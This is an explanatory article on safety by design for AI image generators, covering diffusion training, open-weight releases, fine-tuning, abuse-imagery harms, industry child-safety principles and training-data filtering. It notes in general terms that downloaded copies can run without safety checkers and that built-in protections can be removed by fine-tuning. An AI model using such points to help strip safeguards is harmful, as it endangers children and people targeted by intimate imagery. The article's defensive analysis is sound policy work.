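# Safety by design in AI image generators, and why later restrictions do not reach copies already released

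## How image generators are trained, released and copied

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Image generators existed in the 2010s, but their pictures rarely fooled anyone. That changed in 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August. OpenAI kept its model on its own servers and let people use it only through a service, while Stability AI published its model for anyone to download and run. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats 2022 as the year when making a convincing fake photograph stopped requiring much skill.

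A safeguard that works for an image generator on a company's servers may do nothing for a copy on somebody's laptop. How a generator is trained, what people download, and what they can do with it afterwards help explain why.

### Learning from captioned pictures

Developers train a generator on images paired with captions, most of them from the web, and the usual collections contain billions of pairs. Most of the downloadable generators now in wide use rely on a method called diffusion. During training, a program adds a measured amount of random noise to an image and has a neural network predict what the noise was. The program then compares the prediction with the actual noise and adjusts the network slightly. After enough rounds, the network can separate noise from image well enough to make new images by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time until an image is left. Because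 the network receives the caption along with every training image, it also learns which words go with which shapes and colours.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts that together turn a text description into an image. A text encoder converts the description into numbers. A denoising network removes noise, guided by those numbers. An image decoder, one half of a component called an autoencoder, turns the result into a full-size picture. Developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and take the other two ready-made, so most of the learning about pictures happens in the denoising network.

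The decoder is there because of cost. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and the strongest of them took between 150 and 1,000 days of graphics-processor time to train. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, had the network work on a compressed version of each image instead. Shrinking by a factor of eight, one of the settings they tried, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64. Their training rule fits on one line:

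$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed image after $t$ steps of added noise, $y$ is the caption, $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder, $\epsilon$ is the noise the program added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise. Training minimizes the average squared difference between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_\theta$. Rombach and colleagues wanted to make the technique usable by people without a large laboratory's computers, and they succeeded with Stable Diffusion, which grew out of their work.

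Ganz and Müller (2026) note in *The Weight Is Over* that the denoising network has since changed from an older type called a U-Net to the transformer, the architecture that language models use. Some generators are not diffusion models. In November 2026 Nvidia published one that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*. People can download that model too, so the problem of copies is the same.

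### Weights, and what it takes to run them

The symbol $\theta$ in the formula stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they hold everything the model has learned and are stored in an ordinary file. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), for example, describes a small generator with 5.6 billion weights. The German company, whose founders worked on Stable Diffusion, released it in October 2026. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 11.2 gigabytes. At one byte, with some loss of precision, it takes up 5.6. That is about the size of a high-definition film, and people can copy, back up or pass on the file in the same ways.

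Making such a file is much more expensive than copying it. Training Stable Diffusion took roughly 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time and cost about $600,000, while copying the finished model takes only as long as downloading it.

To run the model at home, a person needs the weights, free software that carries out the denoising steps, and preferably a gaming graphics card. The October model works on cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory and makes a one-megapixel picture in under nine seconds on one consumer card, the RTX 4070. Its predecessor needed about 13 gigabytes, according to *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs' model card (the documentation page that comes with a release). An image takes seconds with a graphics processor and minutes without one, according to Creţu and colleagues. Once the files are on the computer, the model runs without an internet connection, and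 nobody else learns what the person asked for.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model is available only through a service run by its developer or another operator. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. They differ most clearly in what the developer can still see, change and stop.

With a hosted model, every request passes through the operator's computers. The operator can read the request, check the picture before the user sees it, and connect both to an account. It can quickly replace the model or tighten a filter, and the change then applies to everyone. It can also refuse a request, suspend a user or shut down the service. Kamachee and colleagues recount that users of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which was run this way, had to register and could lose their accounts for suspicious activity, and that the company kept updating the system as problems came up.

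The developer of an open-weight model can see how many times it has been downloaded, but cannot stop anything users do with it on their own machines. It can publish an improved version, but the old one stays on users' computers, and they decide whether to switch. Black Forest Labs wrote in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that if someone finds a flaw after release, it is "not possible to fully withdraw all copies of the affected ...". The admission carries some weight because it runs against the interest of the company, which depends on open releases for much of its reputation.

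"Hosted" and "open-weight" are better read as descriptions of a particular release than of a company, since one company may do both and there are positions in between. The October model is open-weight, but Black Forest Labs also runs it as a paid service, from just under one cent a picture. For its newest and faster model, announced in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) on 3 December, the company offers a hosted service and licenses the weights to businesses that want to run them on their own machines. Unlike an anonymous downloader, these businesses have a contract they could lose.

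### Teaching a model one particular dog

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of images. An image generator can draw any number of dogs, but no written description is enough to make it draw your dog. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) solved this with three to five ordinary snapshots. It paired each photograph with a caption that combined a rare, meaningless word with the word "dog", then trained the model a little further until it associated the new word with that dog. The user could then ask for pictures of the dog in new scenes, such as visiting the Acropolis or having a haircut.

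A model trained for long on one dog begins to lose the ability to draw other dogs. To counter this, Ruiz and colleagues first had the original model generate pictures of assorted dogs, then mixed these into the training. They tried the method on 30 subjects, of which 21 were objects such as backpacks and sunglasses and nine were live subjects or pets. The training took about five minutes on a single data-centre processor.

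Ruiz and colleagues adjusted all of the model's layers, so the user has to store a complete new model. An adapter avoids this. The common type, known as LoRA, adds a small set of new weights to the model and trains only those. Hugging Face's technical documentation page *LoRA* puts the resulting files at a few hundred megabytes, which makes them easy to store and share. The adapter for the dog is useless by itself, but someone who already has the main model can load the two together to generate images of the dog.

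A derivative model is one made by fine-tuning an earlier model or merging several. Derivative models are common, and some developers encourage them. Black Forest Labs published a version of its October model specifically as a base for fine-tuning, with support for adapter training from the first day. Civitai, a site where people exchange image models and adapters, reported that users trained 446,000 adapters with its tools in 2024, a figure that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

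### From the developer to the user

Kamachee and colleagues described the supply chain for open-weight video generators, and the supply chain for image generators has the same structure. The small FLUX.2 klein models, the predecessors of the October release, are an example.

Black Forest Labs trained the models and released the four-billion-weight versions under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. It put the files on Hugging Face, a site that stores and distributes models made by others. The model card of one version shows 229,349 downloads in one month.

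A developer called AEmotionStudio put up a mirror, a second copy of Black Forest Labs' model weights, about 15 gigabytes in all. AEmotionStudio's *FLUX Klein 4B* gives the reason as "supply-chain resilience", presumably so that software relying on the model keeps working if the original goes missing. The licence permits this and there is nothing sinister in it, but the mirror would still be there if Black Forest Labs deleted its own page.

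Others change the model before they use it. Ganz, who works at Adobe, and Müller, at Nvidia, replaced the text encoder of FLUX.2 klein with a much smaller one and left the denoising network and the decoder unchanged. This change and compression of the weights cut the memory the whole system needs from 15.1 gigabytes to 5.7. They used the result to build an image editor that runs entirely on the user's machine, and published their code. People outside the industry do similar work. A user named abenzerps offers compressed versions of another developer's open-weight generator in *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, and more than 5,000 people have marked the page as a favourite.

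Companies then build the models into applications. Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft all build on Black Forest Labs' models, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), and the stock-media company Envato accounts for more than 51 million FLUX images. The person who types a prompt into one of these applications need not know which model it uses, or how many people altered that model before it got there.

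The middle of this chain is a loop, because anyone can download a derivative model, modify it again and upload the result. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers and hosting platforms are the chain's bottlenecks. Everything has to pass through them at least once, and they are far fewer than the modifiers or users.

### CSAM and NCII

Most of the dispute over image generators concerns sexual images of children and of people who never agreed to them. The United States defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as "any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct" involving a person under 18. It can be a photograph of a crime or a generated image. Creţu and colleagues add that countries differ over drawings and other plainly fictional depictions. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. A generated image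 counts as NCII only if the person is recognisable. When Black Forest Labs had outside testers examine its models, labellers checked whether someone in the picture appeared undressed and whether that person was still recognisable.

Image generators also raise complaints about copyright and political fakery, but these two weigh more heavily because the victims are identifiable, the damage is direct and the law is comparatively settled. Creţu and colleagues list harm to reputation and mental health, the renewed victimisation of people whose abuse was already on record, and the burden on investigators who must work out which images show a real child in danger. Many countries already criminalise photorealistic generated CSAM that reproduces the likeness of a real child, so hardly anyone argues that a generator should produce it, and the disagreement is about how to prevent it.

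Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. These reports cover material such as written grooming guides as well as images, and the rise partly reflects more people looking, but a fourteenfold increase in one year is hard to explain by attention alone. Fine-tuning also changed who is at risk. Early misuse mostly targeted celebrities, but once a model could learn a new subject from a handful of images, a private person with a few photos online became as easy to target as a celebrity.

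Kamachee and colleagues trace these harms mainly to a few models whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography, released the weights, and added too little protection. Stable Diffusion 1.5 belongs to this early group and stayed available elsewhere after its removal from its original page.

### Four places for a safeguard

A developer who wants to prevent such images can act at four points, and the FLUX.2 klein release has something at each of them.

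1. The training data. The developer removes chosen kinds of images before training begins. Black Forest Labs filtered out several categories of sexual imagery, and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known CSAM.
2. The weights. The developer changes the trained model so that it no longer draws certain things. Black Forest Labs put its models through several rounds of fine-tuning for this purpose, with outside testers attacking them in between.
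3. The software around the weights. Separate programs inspect the request, any uploaded picture, or the finished image, as a safety checker does. Black Forest Labs supplies filters of this sort alongside the model.
4. The service and its terms of use. The operator sets rules, watches for violations, closes accounts and reports crimes. For downloaded models, a licence takes the place of the terms.

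Anyone who downloads the weights necessarily gets the results of the data filtering and safety training, because both have shaped the numbers in the file. The filters come as separate code. The licence for the larger, nine-billion-weight klein models requires users to run the filters or review images by hand. For the four-billion-weight models, Black Forest Labs only encourages this. The model card for the smaller version also lists forbidden uses, including CSAM and NCII, but states that nothing on the card restricts the licence.

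## What safety by design means, and what it does not

People use the phrase "safety by design" for safeguards in the training data, the weights, the surrounding software and the terms of service. The phrase is older than today's image generators. It became popular as advice to companies that ran their products on their own computers, and it applies less well to a model that people can download.

### From factories to social media

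Specialists in workplace safety prefer to remove a hazard while a machine is being designed, because a guard or warning sign added later helps only if people use or heed it. They call this prevention through design. AIHA, the American association of industrial hygienists, applies the idea to AI systems at work and considers "downstream" controls, those added once a system is in use, less desirable.

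In 2018 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, began developing a similar approach for internet companies, and published it as *Safety by Design* (2019). Howell (2026), in *Is Safety by Design Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World*, lists its three principles: the provider's responsibility for safety, users' empowerment and autonomy, and transparency and accountability. Under this approach, a company should look for likely harms and design against them before launch, rather than patch the product after a scandal. The Commissioner's office added assessment tools for companies in June 2021. Collier (2021), in *Key piece of the puzzle*, welcomed them as tools that internet businesses anywhere could use.

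This approach suits a social network because the network always runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can keep redesigning it. Once someone has downloaded an image generator, its developer can no longer change or recall that copy.

What a developer could have foreseen also matters. DreamBooth, which introduced a way to fine-tune a model on a few snapshots, appeared in the same year as Stable Diffusion, so the first developers of open-weight generators had some excuse for not planning against such fine-tuning, but anyone releasing a model now does not.

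### The 2024 principles

In July 2023 Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a responsible technology nonprofit, formed a working group of AI companies, as they recount in *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. The group's work led to principles, announced in April 2024, and a long paper on how to carry them out, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told Marketplace, in *Rethinking the lifecycle of AI when it comes to deepfakes and kids*, that the Australian regulator had established the framework and that the new principles added detail for generative AI.

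Thorn and All Tech Is Human contrast safety by design with "retrofitting safeguards after an issue has occurred". They divide a model's life into development, deployment and maintenance, and recommend 23 measures. They mark 20 of these for open releases, closed releases or both, and the other three are for search engines and social networks. In a closed release, the model's weights are not public, as with a hosted model.

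| Stage | Open and closed releases | Closed only | Open only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | Choose data sources carefully; find, remove and report CSAM in the data; test the model for abuse; mark its output as AI-generated; write data policies; forbid abusive use | None | Keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content |
| Deploy | Give users a way to report problems; assess models before offering them; release in phases; describe child safety work in the model card | Check prompts, uploads and results; act against violators; show warnings to people who ask for CSAM | None |
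| Maintain | Label AI-generated files in reports to the authorities; keep safeguards up to date; monitor how offenders misuse models; invest in tools that protect photographs from manipulation | None | Remove models built to make CSAM; reassess models already on offer |

The measures that apply only to closed models all need someone to watch requests as they arrive. Developers cannot do this once a model has been downloaded, so for open releases Thorn and All Tech Is Human put more weight on the training data. A model trained on ordinary photographs of children and sexual images of adults may be able to combine the two, an ability called compositional generalisation. The two organisations therefore ask developers of open models to keep these kinds of image apart in training data. They do not ask this of closed developers, presumably because a filter on the service might catch the result.

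They also estimate how much each measure would help. They rate both cleaning the training data and checking prompts as "significant", but a written ban on abusive use, which is most of what a licence can offer, as only "incremental".

Before offering a model, a company should find out whether it can produce CSAM. If the model was built for that purpose, nobody should host it. If it only has the ability, the company should hold it back until the problem is fixed. Where retraining or editing the weights is impractical, the company may still run the model as a hosted service, with filters and no downloads. Under this exception, the same model can be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download.

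### Who signed, and what they report

Thorn's *Generative AI Principles* lists eleven companies that have committed to the principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Meta (2024) added that it would apply them "as appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

The list has some odd gaps for image generation. Hugging Face, one of the main places where people download models, helped write the paper but is not a signatory. Black Forest Labs is not one either. Mistral AI is a signatory, but it relies on Black Forest Labs for its images. *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), notes that Mistral AI had not yet confirmed what protections its supplier had in place.

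Stability AI reports that it filters training images with classifiers for sexual content, and that it found no matches when it compared a subset of its current data with lists of known CSAM from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation. It says it also checks what users submit and what the model produces on its paid service. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the company promised annual reports starting in 2025. *Stable Safety* describes the company's safeguards as covering every stage from development to deployment.

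The absence of matches is only mildly reassuring, because the check could detect only known images, covered only part of the data, and examined the company's current data rather than the data used to train its early models. Thorn's first-year summary, *Safety by Design* (2025), also warns that general filters for adult content can miss CSAM, which may look amateurish or have a disguised origin.

Runway, best known for video generators, has not signed but makes similar statements. *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes continuous testing of the company's models and safeguards, which Runway considers especially important as it moves towards generating content in real time. Runway also says it is committed to working with Thorn and the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance. Outsiders cannot tell from this description of its process how often the safeguards fail.

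Civitai and Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, were the first to report progress, in July 2024. By October neither had made further progress, and both cited other priorities, according to Thorn (2025). In the annual report, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, Civitai counts 282 models that it removed after finding they could produce sexual material involving children. Fifteen of them returned with mitigations. Civitai had not yet begun to assess new uploads before hosting them.

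Invoke's entry is the most useful for the question of copies, because the company offers image-generation software both as a hosted service and as a free program that people run themselves. On the hosted service, Invoke detected 3,302 abusive prompts and reported them all to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It has no figures for the free program because it cannot see what users do with it. The free program refuses to load models that Thorn lists as built to make CSAM, but Portnoff and Simpson found that it still lacked a way for users to report other harmful models and did nothing to deter people from asking for abusive images.

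### The objection that nobody checks

All of this is voluntary, and the principles set no penalty for companies that ignore them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety in general, found that without shared minimum regulations, a few motivated firms adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic ones. The same criticism could be made of the child safety principles. The 2024 paper mentions outside audits only as a "further opportunity", among ideas described as premature or too demanding for small organisations. Thorn did not verify the figures in the annual report, and companies could decline its analysis of what they had left undone.

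Thorn is not disinterested either, because it sells detection software and consulting to AI companies, as its brochure shows (Thorn, 2026), and OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses its tools. Still, the reports are not simply advertising. In them, a company reported that it had done nothing for three months, which it would be unlikely to do if it were inventing a flattering record.

Thorn answers that the reports are one part of a three-part plan. They inform the public and create pressure, technical standards then give outside auditors something to measure against, and advice to lawmakers helps turn the workable measures into law. The IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards, is developing the standard. Michael Simpson, who wrote the annual report with Portnoff, chairs the working group, which voted in September 2025 to send its draft to a ballot. The IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy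 Digital Experiences for Children* lists the project without the approval year that finished standards carry, so the standard was probably still a draft in 2026. Even once approved, it will be a "recommended practice", which companies can disregard unless a law or a contract requires it.

The signatories mostly give practical reasons for the gaps. Civitai says it lacks the hardware and automated tools to test every model, and Mistral AI was waiting for the details of European rules. Meta points out that US law forbids making CSAM even to test a safeguard, which is a real obstacle. The British government has moved to let authorised organisations carry out such tests. But none of the signatories' reasons explains why an outsider could not check a company's data filtering records or its count of blocked requests.

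In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a protocol with Thorn that builds on the 2024 principles. Thorn (2025) hopes it will make audits possible. The next month the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether it would make the recommendations compulsory for all AI developers. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not commit to making them compulsory, so they remain voluntary for now.

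### When a safeguard arrives and where it sits

Critics of late fixes often contrast safety by design with "restrictions applied after deployment", a phrase that conflates when someone adds a safeguard with whether it is inside or outside the model's weights.

| | Inside the weights | Outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Filtered training data; fine-tuning for safety | Safety checker; licence; planned filters on a service |
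| After release | A retrained or edited version | Tighter filters; closed accounts; removal from a hosting platform |

A safety checker released with an open-weight model is a separate program, so whoever runs a copy of the model decides whether to run the checker too. The checker counts as safety by design if timing is the only test, but for restricting copies, it matters more that the checker is outside the weights than that it was included from the first day.

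The date still matters for changes to the weights themselves, because a copy includes only the changes made before it.

A safeguard counts as inside the weights only if it is part of the file that people download. Civitai made some models less able to produce abusive images by using a small adapter that suppresses a chosen concept. The adapter changes what a model can draw, but Civitai first applied it to models that it runs on its own servers. At the time of the annual report, it was still working on extending the protection to the other models on its site. Copies of those models downloaded without the adapter did not have this protection.

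A safeguard built into the weights file is not necessarily permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, warns that users can bypass built-in protections through fine-tuning, and the UK AI Security Institute adds that this can be quick and cheap. Someone still has to remove a built-in safeguard, though, whereas one outside the weights can be missing simply because nobody installed it.

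Later measures are still useful. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute argues that checks before release alone cannot fully prevent misuse, and that protection also has to cover how people distribute and use models.

### Moderation and provenance marking

Content moderation means reviewing what people have made or posted and deciding what to do about it, one image or account at a time and usually after the event. A design decision changes what every user can do. The two overlap when a company plans its moderation in advance, which is why the 2024 principles include reporting buttons and human review. But a company that releases a model with no protection and then hires moderators has not designed for safety.

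Provenance marking means attaching information about where an image came from, either as metadata in the file or as a watermark hidden in the picture. It does not stop anyone from making abusive images, but Thorn and All Tech Is Human include it because investigators searching for a child in danger need to know quickly whether a picture shows a real child. Metadata is easy to remove, and Thorn found that almost no open-source releases had adopted provenance marking. For open models, the 2024 paper suggests training the image decoder to add a watermark, so that every copy of the model would include the watermarking.

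### Four test cases

The eSafety Commissioner and Thorn use "safety by design" broadly, to cover the whole life of a product, from choosing data to handling complaints. A narrower reading covers only what is in the model's weights. Portnoff came close to this reading when she told TechTarget that the goal was models "not capable of producing this type of abuse material", though she then spoke of making them "less capable".

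| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted generator with filters planned before launch | Yes | No |
| Open-weight model with filtered data and no checker | Yes, if the developer also tests and maintains it | Yes |
| Open-weight model with unfiltered data and a checker switched on by default | In part | No |
| Model withdrawn after a scandal | No, if withdrawal was the first safeguard | No |

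The hosted generator shows why the narrow reading is too strict as a general definition. Its developer anticipated abuse and built the defences before anyone could use the product. The filters are separate from the weights, but this hardly matters while users don't have the weights. If the weights leaked, people could run the model without the filters.

The open-weight model with filtered data has its main protection in the model itself, which is what people copy. The missing checker is a weakness but does not disqualify the model as safety by design, since the 2024 paper recommends checking inputs and outputs only for closed releases. The paper's suggested model card does have a place to state whether the developer added a safety filter and, if not, why not. Filtered data alone would not satisfy the broad reading, which also requires testing before release and some attention afterwards.

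The model with the checker is the one most likely to mislead a buyer or a regulator. Its developer planned ahead, and the checker protects people who would otherwise get an explicit picture by accident. But it does little to stop someone who wants such pictures, because that person controls the computer the checker runs on.

Withdrawal is harder to classify, because the "maintain" stage includes taking down unsafe models. A developer who filtered the data, tested the model and later withdrew it over a newly discovered flaw would be following the principles, but one whose first safeguard is withdrawal is retrofitting, which the principles were supposed to replace. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an example of this difference. It remained available elsewhere after it was removed from its original page. Thorn, in a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, calls it a "uniquely high risk" because its training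 data contained CSAM and mixed sexual images of adults with ordinary pictures of children. Taking down the page did not change the effects of those data decisions in the copies people already had.

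## Filtering the training data

The effects of a decision about training data last as long as copies of the model do, which helps when the developer chose to leave out something harmful. Developers already discard images for other reasons, such as small size or a useless caption. Creţu and colleagues point out that this quality filtering cannot stop a model from drawing a particular thing, and that filtering by content is less common.

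### How developers build a filter

In 2021, OpenAI wanted to release a small version of GLIDE, a text-to-image model that came before DALL·E 2. *GLIDE* (2021) describes how the company filtered the training data first.

1. Define the category. OpenAI chose people, violent objects and hate symbols, and counted human-like objects as people.
2. Train or choose a classifier, a program that sorts images into those that belong to the category and those that do not. For people, OpenAI collected yes-or-no labels for several thousand random images. A ready-made network called CLIP turned each image into a list of numbers, and the classifier learned which numbers went with people.
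3. Set a threshold. The classifier gives each image a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the image goes. OpenAI set the threshold so that the classifier missed fewer than 1% of the images with people in them.
4. Remove everything above the threshold, in this case from a collection of several hundred million images.
5. Train the model on the rest.

OpenAI's testers then tried to get the finished model to draw people, and never got a recognisable one.

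Most of the difficulty in filtering is in defining what to remove and building a classifier that can find it. OpenAI's early classifier for detecting people missed some who were poorly lit or partly hidden, until OpenAI switched to a version of CLIP that picks up finer detail. For hate symbols, a keyword search of the dataset found hardly any examples, so OpenAI used a search engine to collect pictures of two symbols common in the United States. OpenAI expected that other hate symbols remained in the data.

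A filter also affects only the parts of a generator that are trained on the filtered data. A ready-made text encoder retains what it learned from other data. When OpenAI paired the filtered GLIDE with a public version of CLIP trained on unfiltered images, the combination could produce some face-like shapes.

### Missed images and wrongly removed ones

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake, which engineers measure separately. Recall is the share of unwanted images that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed images that were unwanted.

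$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{caught}}{\text{caught}+\text{missed}} \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{caught}}{\text{caught}+\text{wrongly removed}}$$

A lower threshold catches more unwanted images but also removes more harmless ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls. OpenAI favoured recall for DALL·E 2, explaining in 2022 that it could always teach a model something new later, whereas making a model forget is much harder. Its filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, or at least ten million, and most of those broke none of its rules.

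High recall is difficult to confirm at this scale. OpenAI checked the GLIDE people filter on 1,024 images, inspected those the classifier had passed, and found no people. That result is encouraging, but at 95% confidence it is still compatible with a miss in about every 300 images. In a collection of a hundred million, that would be about 300,000 pictures of people.

Classifiers also differ in what they include in a category. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran four publicly available safety classifiers over the same 7.94 million images. One flagged 1.2% as unsafe and another 12.8%. Outsiders therefore learn little from a developer's report that it "removed unsafe images" unless the developer also names the classifier and the threshold.

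### OpenAI's paired models

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI refined its method and used it to filter out graphic violence and sexual content. To train the classifier, it started with a few hundred examples of each category and then repeatedly chose new images for people to label. Some were images the classifier had flagged, many of them wrongly, and others resembled images it had missed. To find the second group, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which known examples they missed, and searched the whole collection for similar images.

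OpenAI tested the filters by training two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit and less violent content when asked for it. OpenAI gave no figures for the size of the difference.

Filtering also made the model more biased towards men, which OpenAI had not expected. When asked for a picture of a chief executive, the unfiltered model drew more men than women, but the filtered one drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Either would make the filter discard more pictures of women. Caption counts supported this, since filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%.

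OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats but 75% of the dogs. Counting every remaining dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI did this automatically, with a second classifier that looked at an image and estimated whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. The weight of an image $x$ was

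$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

An image counted four times if the classifier put the chance that it came from the unfiltered data at 80%. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad groups that the filter had thinned out. With the weights, the 14% fall became a 1% fall, and the 6% fall became a 1% rise.

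Weighting the remaining pictures cannot restore the variety lost with the discarded ones. For its next model, OpenAI loosened its filters for sexual and violent imagery in general and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexualisation, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more data to train on and reduced the bias against pictures of women. An early version of the model could still produce sexual images. OpenAI dealt with them partly by checking requests and finished pictures, and could rely on these checks because it did not release the model's weights.

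### Why removing illegal images is not enough

A developer could remove every illegal image from a dataset and still end up with a model that can make new ones, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. This ability, called compositional generalisation, also makes the models useful, since it lets them draw an avocado-shaped chair without having seen one.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The model trained on four: a large red circle, and three shapes that each differed from it in one respect. It learned to draw the other four too, including a small blue triangle, although its training images included no blue triangles and no small triangles.

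The ability appeared suddenly. To draw a small blue triangle, the model has to get the shape, colour and size all right, so its success rate is roughly the three rates multiplied together. If each rate is 50%, it succeeds 12.5% of the time, and if each is 95%, it succeeds about 86% of the time. A model tested halfway through training could therefore seem unable to combine two things when it is close to doing so. Okawa and colleagues also found that rarer features took considerably more training to combine, which suggests that reducing the number of images of one kind delays the combination but does not necessarily prevent it.

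The researchers who trained models on shapes compare those shapes to laboratory mice and warn against applying the results directly to large generators. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) comes a little closer to real use by testing models on photographs of celebrities that varied in gender, hair colour and smile. The models again trained on four combinations and had to produce the missing ones. Success was associated with a training method that works with continuous values, as diffusion does, and with complete information about each picture's features. Most downloadable generators use diffusion, so they belong to the kind that recombines features well.

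Recombination sometimes fails for no obvious reason. Okawa and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when asked for pandas in unusual colours it changed the background or the lighting instead. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that failures increase as more combinations are missing from the training data. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that the number of different combinations in the data mattered more than the number of images. Their models also did poorly outside the range of their training data. One type, trained on pictures of two to seven circles, got the number right only 52.5% of the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine.

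These failures offer little reassurance to a developer who trains on the web, where people of all ages appear in an enormous variety of scenes, because such variety helped the small models recombine concepts. The results are more useful as a guide to what a filter should remove. If models are better at recombining concepts from their training data than at producing new ones, removing one concept entirely should protect more than removing only the images that show the forbidden combination.

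### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Creţu and colleagues apply this reasoning to CSAM, whose American definition combines a person under 18 with sexually explicit conduct. A dataset without any CSAM can still contain many lawful images of each element separately. To prevent a model from combining them, a developer has to remove at least one element entirely, which also removes any CSAM because it contains both.

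| What the filter removes | What the model can still learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only CSAM | Children and adult sexual content | The model may combine the two |
| All people | Neither | The model cannot draw people at all |
| Sexual content | Children | The category is hard to define, and so hard to detect |
| Children | Adult sexual content | The model gets worse at ordinary pictures involving children |

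OpenAI removed images of people from GLIDE's training data, a drastic step that few users of a commercial generator would accept. Black Forest Labs removed sexual imagery, as Stability AI had done for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children, because "child" is the narrower and clearer category. Their definition covers paintings and partly visible bodies as well as photographs, since a model can learn what a child looks like from any of them.

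Thorn and All Tech Is Human let developers choose whether to remove adult sexual content or depictions of children from their training data. They ask only for "best efforts" to keep the two separate, in video and audio as well as still images. They are stricter about models built to make people look younger, and say the training data for these models should contain no adult sexual content.

The two organisations also suggest a way to test a model without making CSAM, which is illegal even for testing. A developer can check separately whether the model draws children and whether it draws adult sexual content. If it does both readily and is good at combining things in general, that is a warning sign. This evidence is indirect, and the organisations acknowledge that researchers do not yet know exactly when models can combine what they have learned. They also concede that overcleaning a dataset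 could weaken a model at unrelated tasks. In its 2025 review of the signatories' progress, Thorn wrote that more companies still needed a strategy for this risk.

### One model trained on seven datasets

OpenAI's comparison of paired models did not settle how much filtering helps. Friedrich and colleagues measured this by training the same generator, with 1.2 billion weights, on seven datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. They then gave every model the same 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial (chosen to draw out unsafe images). They used a classifier called LlavaGuard to label the training data and evaluate the generated images, and evaluated those images again with three other classifiers.

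| Training data | Images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged image removed | 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| Original collection | 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| Unsafe images duplicated | 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| Unsafe images duplicated further | 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| Random subset | 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
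| Smaller random subset | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| Subset with all the unsafe images | 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

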